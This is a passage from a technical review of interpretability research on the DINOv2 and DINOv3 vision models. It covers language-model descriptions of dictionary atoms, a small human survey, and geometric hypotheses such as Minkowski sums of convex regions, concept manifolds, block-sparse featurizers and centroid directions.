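A language model's description of an atom can be wrong, as an example from a DINOv2 dictionary shows. In the example captions, the atom had an activation of 5 for a cell of grass, 6 for a leaf, 6 for a cloudy sky and 3 for a bird's feathers. The language model concluded that the atom responds to green vegetation, which leaves out the sky. "Whatever surrounds the bird" would describe these four cells better. The language model's description still reached a correlation of 0.76, well above average.

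High correlations are easier to reach because half of the test photographs strongly activate the atom and half are random. A description that only distinguishes the two groups can achieve some correlation, even if it doesn't identify where in the photograph the atom is active.

The table gives the average correlations for the small DINOv2. Each dictionary had 12,288 atoms, and the averages cover about 200 atoms that were often and strongly active.

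| Dictionary for DINOv2 | Atoms active per patch | CUB birds | ImageNet, 100 categories | Caltech 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE with L1 penalty | about 6,150 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| TopK SAE | about 2,460 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Matching pursuit | at most 100 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.38 |

The best correlation, 0.43, means the predictions account for only about 19% of the variation in activity, although all nine DINOv2 dictionaries had an $R^2$ above 0.91.

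The first two dictionaries are hardly sparse. A patch token in this model has only 384 numbers, and the TopK dictionary uses more than six times that many active atoms to describe it, while Fel and colleagues allowed eight active atoms. The low scores are therefore weak evidence about the much sparser dictionaries that other researchers have used to study DINOv2. The matching-pursuit results are more relevant, and they are higher on two of the three datasets.

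### A small check with people

To test whether the score reflects human understanding, Chiaburu and colleagues ran a survey on two matching-pursuit atoms from DINOv2. One responded to tree branches and the other to water. Participants saw five photographs for each atom, with its activation in every cell marked as low, medium or high. They described what the atom responds to, then predicted its activation in ten more photographs.

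The analysis used the answers of 16 people. Six of the 20 test photographs had no activation, and the researchers analysed those separately. Across the other 14, the language model's correlation with the real activations tended to be higher on photographs where people's correlation was also higher ($r = 0.62$, 95% interval 0.13 to 0.87), though the relationship could be anywhere from weak to strong.

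The study tested only two atoms, branches and water, and both are easy to name. The people and the language model both did better on water, which could by itself produce part of the correlation. The researchers also dropped participants whose descriptions of both atoms were missing or very vague, such as "I don't know". That makes sense for comparing predictions, but it removes the people who could not say what the atoms mean. Using the score to rate whole dictionaries requires evidence that people also struggle with low-scoring atoms, and two atoms are too few to show this.

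The language model scored higher than the average participant on both atoms (0.66 against 0.51 for branches, and 0.88 against 0.63 for water), although it worked from captions while the participants saw the photographs. When Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the captions in another test, the average score fell from 0.35 to −0.01, so the predictions depend on what the captions describe.

### Why the scores disagree

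Chiaburu and colleagues computed seven measures for 27 combinations of vision model, dataset and dictionary type. Only three pairs of measures had an absolute correlation above 0.6, and all of these measured the dictionary's structure, such as how many atoms are active or how similar the atoms are. The Monosemanticity Score and the language-model score did not correlate. In DINOv2's final layer, for example, the original coordinates had a higher Monosemanticity Score than the atoms (0.060 against 0.050) but a lower language-model score (0.28 against 0.35).

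Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that no single metric of this kind can establish that a dictionary is interpretable. That is probably right, since the metrics measure different things. But their Monosemanticity Score results may have a simpler cause. The formula they give divides by the number of photograph pairs, which gives higher scores to units that are active more often. As that formula would predict, the dictionary with the most active atoms scored highest and the one with the fewest scored lowest for every combination of model and dataset. The scores were also far below those of Pach and colleagues, which Chiaburu and colleagues link to training on patches instead of whole images. Recomputing the scores with the total weight in the denominator would show how much of the disagreement remains.

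### Four explanations for low scores

A low score may be the fault of the feature, or of the words and lists that researchers compare it with. Each explanation predicts something different:

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Poor features | People who see the atom's photographs cannot tell when it will be active, and a better dictionary raises the score |
| Poor captions | The score rises when the language model sees the photographs themselves, with the atom unchanged |
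| Missing vocabulary | People agree on a name that is not on the list, and adding it raises the score |
| No word for the feature | People can predict the atom's activity from examples but not from another person's description |

Poor features are part of the problem. On the ImageNet photographs, the matching-pursuit dictionary scored 0.43 and the TopK dictionary 0.08 with the same vision model, captioning model and procedure. Captions alone are unlikely to explain a gap this large. The distance between atoms and linear probes in the study by Klotz and colleagues is further evidence of poor features. Some poor features come from a lack of data. For "purple underparts", none of the four photographs that most strongly activated the matched atoms showed the attribute, which is very rare in CUB. DINOv2 may represent purple plumage well, but a dictionary trained on so few examples is unlikely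 to learn an atom for it.

Captions probably lose fine detail most of all. Each cell of the 4-by-4 grid covers 16 of DINOv2's patches, and the method averages the atom's activation over them. A border atom active on a narrow strip would be hard to recognise from that average and a caption such as "a close-up of a bird's feathers". If so, a finer grid should help border and curve atoms much more than atoms for water. Captions were evidently good enough for branches and water in the survey, but Gu and colleagues compared written sentences with pictures for DINOv3 and showed that words do lose some information.

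Some mismatches come from how the list divides up attributes. For "orange upperparts", the four photographs that most strongly activated the matched atoms all showed orange birds, but in three of them the orange was on the underside. A person would call this an orange feature, but the annotations count those three photographs as errors. Klotz and colleagues also suggest that some unmatched atoms may represent low-level or background properties, which a list of bird attributes would not include. A longer list would help in these cases but would also produce more chance matches, so an untrained dictionary would have to be tested on the same list for comparison.

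There is least evidence about features that have no name. Colin and colleagues' participants could often point to where a DINOv2 atom would be active after seeing examples, without having to name it. But they were not asked to describe the atoms, so some of the atoms they located may have had ordinary names. One experiment could separate most of these explanations by giving the same atoms to three groups. The first group would see example photographs and write a description, the second would read only that description, and the third would read only the closest entry on a prepared list. All three would then predict the atom's activity on the same new photographs. If the first group did well and the second badly, the meaning would be hard to put into words. If the second did well and the third badly, the list would lack an adequate description. If even the first group did badly, the atom would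 probably have no meaning that people can recognise, or people would need to see more examples.

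## Whether a visual concept is a direction or a region

A feature may also fail to match a named concept because it captures only part of that concept. The dictionary method treats each feature, or atom, as a direction, so a patch can only have more or less of it. If DINOv2 instead represents fur as a region containing many kinds of fur, each atom might cover only part of that region, and "fur" would not describe any single atom well. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel and colleagues looked for signs of such regions in their 32,000-atom dictionary for DINOv2-B and in the patch tokens.

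### Aligned atoms and opposite atoms

Under the linear representation hypothesis, any two atoms should be nearly at right angles. With 32,000 atoms of length 1 in 768 dimensions, the largest absolute dot product between two different atoms must be at least about 0.036. Fel and colleagues found that their atoms were further from this ideal than random vectors. Most pairs were only weakly aligned, but some atoms formed tight clusters, and the dictionary was concentrated in relatively few dimensions.

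A defender of the hypothesis can reply that it concerns the model's features, which the dictionary only estimates. Training the dictionary lowers the squared reconstruction error, so it may place more atoms in the dimensions where activations vary most, as Fel and colleagues acknowledge. Splitting "fur" into "dog fur" and "cat fur" would also produce aligned atoms.

The archetypal constraint might contribute too. Each atom is a weighted average of real activations, so any component that all activations share appears in every atom. For example, the made-up activations (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9 because of their shared first coordinate. But a large shared component can't be the main cause, because some atoms point in opposite directions, which it would prevent.

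One way to test the defender's reply is to train the same kind of dictionary on artificial activations built from nearly orthogonal directions, with variances as uneven as DINOv2's. If those atoms also cluster, the method is enough to explain the clustering.

The opposite pairs include left and right, white and black shirts, and vertical and horizontal lines. Their dot products are close to −1, but under the hypothesis they should be near 0. A strong defence of the hypothesis is that left and right are a single direction. The dictionary allows only non-negative coefficients, so it needs two atoms, $w$ and $-w$, to represent a feature that runs from −1 to 1 along $w$.

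Line orientation is harder to explain this way, because a line looks the same after a half turn. A natural code for a line at angle $\theta$ is $(\cos 2\theta, \sin 2\theta)$, which puts horizontal lines at (1, 0), vertical lines at (−1, 0) and the two diagonals at (0, 1) and (0, −1). The atoms for horizontal and vertical can therefore be opposite even if the feature is a circle. Lines drawn at 45 degrees could show whether orientation is a single axis or a circle. If it is an axis, they should fall near its middle. If it is a circle, they should be as far from the centre as horizontal and vertical lines are, but in a different direction.

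### Position, and smooth sets of tokens

The three position atoms that are always weakly active conflict with sparsity, but a defender of the hypothesis can add a small dense part to account for them. Fel and colleagues also found that position information takes up many dimensions in early layers but shrinks to a flat two-dimensional sheet in the last ones, which is still linear because two directions describe it.

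The patch tokens of a single image pose a more general challenge. In PCA colour maps, the colours change smoothly across an object, and a few components explain much of the variation. To test whether position was responsible, Fel and colleagues trained linear decoders to predict each token's position, then removed the dimensions the decoders used. The maps remained smooth. Position mostly affected the third to fifth components, not the strongest ones.

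This rules out linearly readable position as the whole explanation, but a sparse sum of directions could produce the same maps. Neighbouring patches often show the same surface, and attention mixes their contents. If only ten features are active in a photograph, its tokens lie in at most ten dimensions. If the coefficient for fur also fades gradually towards the edge of the animal, the tokens form a smooth set. PCA can hide gaps between tokens when those gaps lie in the components it leaves out, although Fel and colleagues are right that it can't create curvature, because it is linear.

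### Sums of convex regions

Fel and colleagues propose the *Minkowski Representation Hypothesis* to explain these observations together. In their example, a token is the sum of a position near "rabbit" among animals, one near "brown" among colours and one near "fluffy" among textures.

The hypothesis uses two ideas from geometry. The convex hull, which earlier constrained the archetypal dictionary, contains all the weighted averages of some points. For three points that are not in a line, it is a filled triangle. The *Minkowski sum* of two sets contains every result of adding a point from one to a point from the other:

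$$P \oplus Q = \{\,p + q : p \in P,\ q \in Q\,\}$$

If $P$ is the line segment from (0, 0) to (2, 0) and $Q$ the segment from (0, 0) to (0, 1), their Minkowski sum is a filled rectangle, 2 wide and 1 high.

In the hypothesis, each region is the convex hull of a few landmarks called *archetypes*, such as a rabbit, a fox and a cat. A token $x$ is then

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} \sum_j z_{ij}\, a_{ij}, \qquad z_{ij} \ge 0, \quad \sum_j z_{ij} = 1$$

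where $S$ is a small set of active regions and $a_{ij}$ is archetype $j$ of region $i$. A token could be three quarters rabbit and one quarter cat, but never more than entirely rabbit. A direction has no such maximum. The idea comes partly from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, who described concepts as convex regions. If two objects belong to a category, he argued, so does everything on a straight path between them.

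Attention gives the hypothesis some theoretical support. For each token, attention head $h$ averages the value vectors $v_{h,i}$ of all tokens, using weights $\alpha_{h,i}$ from a softmax. The layer then multiplies each head's result by a matrix $W_h$ and adds the heads together:

$$y = \sum_h W_h \sum_i \alpha_{h,i}\, v_{h,i}$$

The attention weights are non-negative and add up to 1, so each head's output lies in the convex hull of its value vectors. Multiplying by $W_h$ maps this hull to another convex hull, and the sum of the heads' projected outputs lies in the Minkowski sum of the mapped hulls.

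The argument is correct, but it would hold equally well for an untrained network. The value vectors also come from the photograph being processed, so the corners of the hulls change from image to image, and the argument gives no reason why any corner should mean "rabbit". Every head always contributes, whereas under the hypothesis only a few regions are active. The layer also adds $y$ to the token's previous vector, and a nonlinear feed-forward network then processes the result. The argument therefore makes convex regions plausible but does not show that DINOv2's final tokens have this structure.

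If the hypothesis is right, activation maximisation should move a token towards a point, the archetype, instead of as far as possible along a direction. A map of a photograph would show how each patch's weight is split among the archetypes of one region, for example how much of the patch is rabbit and how much is cat.

### Many sums give the same token

Even if the hypothesis is true, it may not be possible to recover the regions from the activations, because different pairs of regions can have the same sum. For example, [0, 1] ⊕ [0, 1] and [0, 0.5] ⊕ [0, 1.5] both give [0, 2]. Knowing the regions exactly also doesn't determine which point in each region a token came from. If both regions are [0, 1], a token with the value 1.0 could be 0.3 + 0.7 or 0.5 + 0.5.

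The first problem does not arise for the rectangle above, because its two segments lie in separate dimensions, so a point such as (1.5, 0.4) can only be (1.5, 0) + (0, 0.4). But a model with many regions may not have enough dimensions to keep them all separate. Fel and colleagues prove that a Minkowski sum can generally be decomposed in more than one way. They suggest using attention weights and earlier layers to recover what went into the sum.

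Sparse codes have a similar problem, but if every two atoms have a dot product below $1/(2k-1)$ in absolute value, no other code with $k$ or fewer active atoms can produce the same vector. For the eight active atoms in the DINOv2 dictionary, the limit is 1/15, or about 0.067. The dot products of the aligned and opposite pairs are far above this in absolute value, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

### Three preliminary tests

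Fel and colleagues first tested the hypothesis by comparing two kinds of path between tokens from the last layer of DINOv2-B. Straight lines soon left the area where real tokens lie. Paths that stepped between neighbouring tokens stayed close to it, as they must by construction. A Minkowski sum of convex regions is itself convex, so a straight line between two of its points never leaves it. The straight-line result therefore fits the hypothesis only if different tokens use different regions, or if real tokens fill only part of the sum.

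The reconstruction from about ten archetypes per image, described earlier, was another test. Ten points span at most nine dimensions, and nine principal components would reconstruct the tokens at least as accurately. The result is therefore good evidence that an image's tokens vary along few dimensions, but weak evidence that they lie in a region with meaningful corners. The reconstruction also used a single hull per image, so it did not test a sum of several hulls.

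In the last test, Fel and colleagues recorded which archetypes tend to be active together and sorted the results by clustering. The sorted table showed blocks, as expected if the archetypes belong to separate regions. But clustering can make blocks visible in many kinds of data, and features that often appear together in photographs would produce them too. The researchers call all this evidence preliminary and note that other geometries could produce the same patterns.

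### Curved sets that look like many features

A feature could also be a curved set. Hue, for example, runs from red through yellow, green and blue back to red, so a model might place hues on a circle. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes an activation as a sum of points from a few such sets, called *manifolds*. This is similar to the Minkowski hypothesis, but the sets can be thin and curved instead of filled and flat-sided. A direction is the special case in which the set is a straight ray.

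An SAE can represent a circle of hues with four atoms, at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), because their non-negative combinations reach every point. It could also tile the circle with twelve atoms, 30 degrees apart, and activate only the nearest one. Every hue is then within 15 degrees of an atom, so the reconstruction loses at most $\sin^2 15°$, or 6.7%, of the squared length. Someone looking at the galleries would find twelve colour detectors and might not notice that they form a circle.

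In this tiling, neighbouring atoms have a dot product of 0.87 and atoms on opposite sides have a dot product of −1. Tiled circles could therefore explain both the clusters and some of the opposite pairs in the DINOv2 dictionary. This is a conjecture, because Bhalla and colleagues experimented on synthetic data and the language model Llama 3.1 8B. In Llama, SAEs spread features such as days of the week and years over many overlapping atoms, more than the features' dimensions required.

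To find atoms that belong to the same manifold, Bhalla and colleagues estimated whether one atom being active makes another more or less likely to be active, after accounting for the other atoms. This method correctly grouped atoms for colours, days and temperature, while comparing the atoms' directions did not. For vision models, the equivalent visualisation would be a series of galleries ordered along the manifold, instead of one gallery per atom.

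### Blocks of dimensions

At the interpretability company Goodfire, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, built the multidimensional feature into the dictionary. Their *block-sparse featurizer* groups atoms into blocks and chooses whole blocks instead of single atoms. In one version, each block $D_g$ contains $b$ perpendicular directions. Up to a scale factor, the code and the reconstruction are

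$$z_g = x D_g^\top, \qquad \hat x = \sum_{g \in S} z_g D_g$$

where $S$ contains the $k$ blocks with the largest norms $\|z_g\|$. The coordinates can be negative, so a single two-dimensional block can hold the whole circle of hues.

The researchers trained these dictionaries on DINOv3 and compared them with SAEs by *description length*, the number of bits needed to record an activation to a given accuracy. Much of the blocks' saving comes from recording which parts are active. Choosing 4 blocks out of 1,000 takes about 35 bits, while choosing 12 atoms out of 3,000 takes about 110. Larger blocks require more coordinates, however, and the shortest descriptions came from blocks of two to four dimensions. The calculation also treats every combination of atoms as equally likely. If certain atoms regularly appear together, a code that used this pattern would need fewer bits for the SAE.

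Even blocks of 16 dimensions used only about three of them on average. This figure is the *stable rank*, which is the total energy of a block's code divided by the energy along its strongest axis. Energies of 4, 4, 2 and 2, for example, give 12/4 = 3. The researchers conclude that visual concepts in DINOv3 typically have two to four dimensions. However, three unrelated features sharing a block could also give a stable rank of 3.

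Such sharing does occur in synthetic tests. In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) built activations from 128 known features, half of them straight and half curved, and found blocks that contained up to three straight features. Blocks still recovered the features much better than SAE atoms, with an average $R^2$ of 0.77 against 0.36. Grouping the SAE's atoms after training raised its score to as much as 0.65. A block may also contain only part of a feature. Some curved features were split between two blocks, even when the number of active blocks matched the number of active features. In brief experiments on DINOv3 and CLIP, most features were spread over several blocks, and the researchers had to remove quite a few blocks at once to see an effect.

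The best-tested blocks in DINOv3 concern lighting. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues rendered twelve three-dimensional models while changing the direction and height of the sun, then looked for blocks that varied with the lighting. One block varied with the amount of light reaching the object, and another with the amount of cast shadow, whatever the object was. This is stronger evidence than the median-blur test on DINOv2's shadow atoms, because the renderer changed only the light. But a single direction could also vary with brightness, so the experiment is better evidence that these blocks represent lighting than that a block is needed to represent it.

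Picturing a block requires two maps. A heatmap of $\|z_g\|$ shows where the feature is present, and a colour map shows which part of the block each patch occupies. The colours come from a PCA of that block's contributions alone, so unlike an ordinary PCA map, they do not mix in other features. Fel, Kowal and Byun, in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, show a DINOv3 block for arches that is red at the bottom of an arch, yellow in the middle and green at the top. Synthesised images can also show a path through a block, whereas an SAE atom would provide only one point on it. When the researchers ran MACO at several points along a path in another block, the images changed gradually from cabbage leaves to cauliflower florets.

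### Directions in what the network computes

*The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* keeps directions but looks for them among different vectors. For an input $x$ to some part of the network, the *centroid* is

$$\mu(x) = J(x)^\top \mathbf{1}$$

where $J(x)$ holds the derivative of every output with respect to every input, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. Each entry of $\mu$ shows how much the sum of the outputs changes when one input rises slightly.

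Suppose a small network has the outputs $\max(0, x_1)$ and $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$. At (3, 1) both outputs are active and the centroid is (2, −1). At (6, 2) the activations are twice as large, but the centroid is the same. At (1, 3) the second output is zero and the centroid is (1, 0). Centroids therefore group inputs by how the network processes them. In a test on artificially coloured pictures of clothing, a probe could read the colour from activations even when colour was irrelevant to the network's task, but could read it from centroids only to the extent that colour was useful for the task.

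The paper trained SAEs on the last feed-forward block of DINOv2 and DINOv3, using a ten-category subset of ImageNet. Atoms learned from DINOv2's centroids had close matches in the DINOv3 dictionary, but for many atoms learned from activations, the best match had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4. The paper takes this as evidence that the centroid features are less arbitrary. But separately trained networks need not use the same coordinates, so a low similarity doesn't show that a feature is missing. A high similarity could also come from a component common to all centroids. Rotating one model's vectors before training its SAE would show how much the comparison depends on the coordinates.

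When the chosen part of the network starts at the pixels, the centroid has one value for each colour channel of each pixel, so it can be displayed as a picture of what influences the output. Averaging the centroids of many slightly altered copies of the image makes outlines clearer. The published examples use other vision networks, ConvNeXt and Swin. These pictures can miss important pixels. If brightening a pixel raises one output by 1 and lowers another by 1, the effects cancel and the pixel appears blank.
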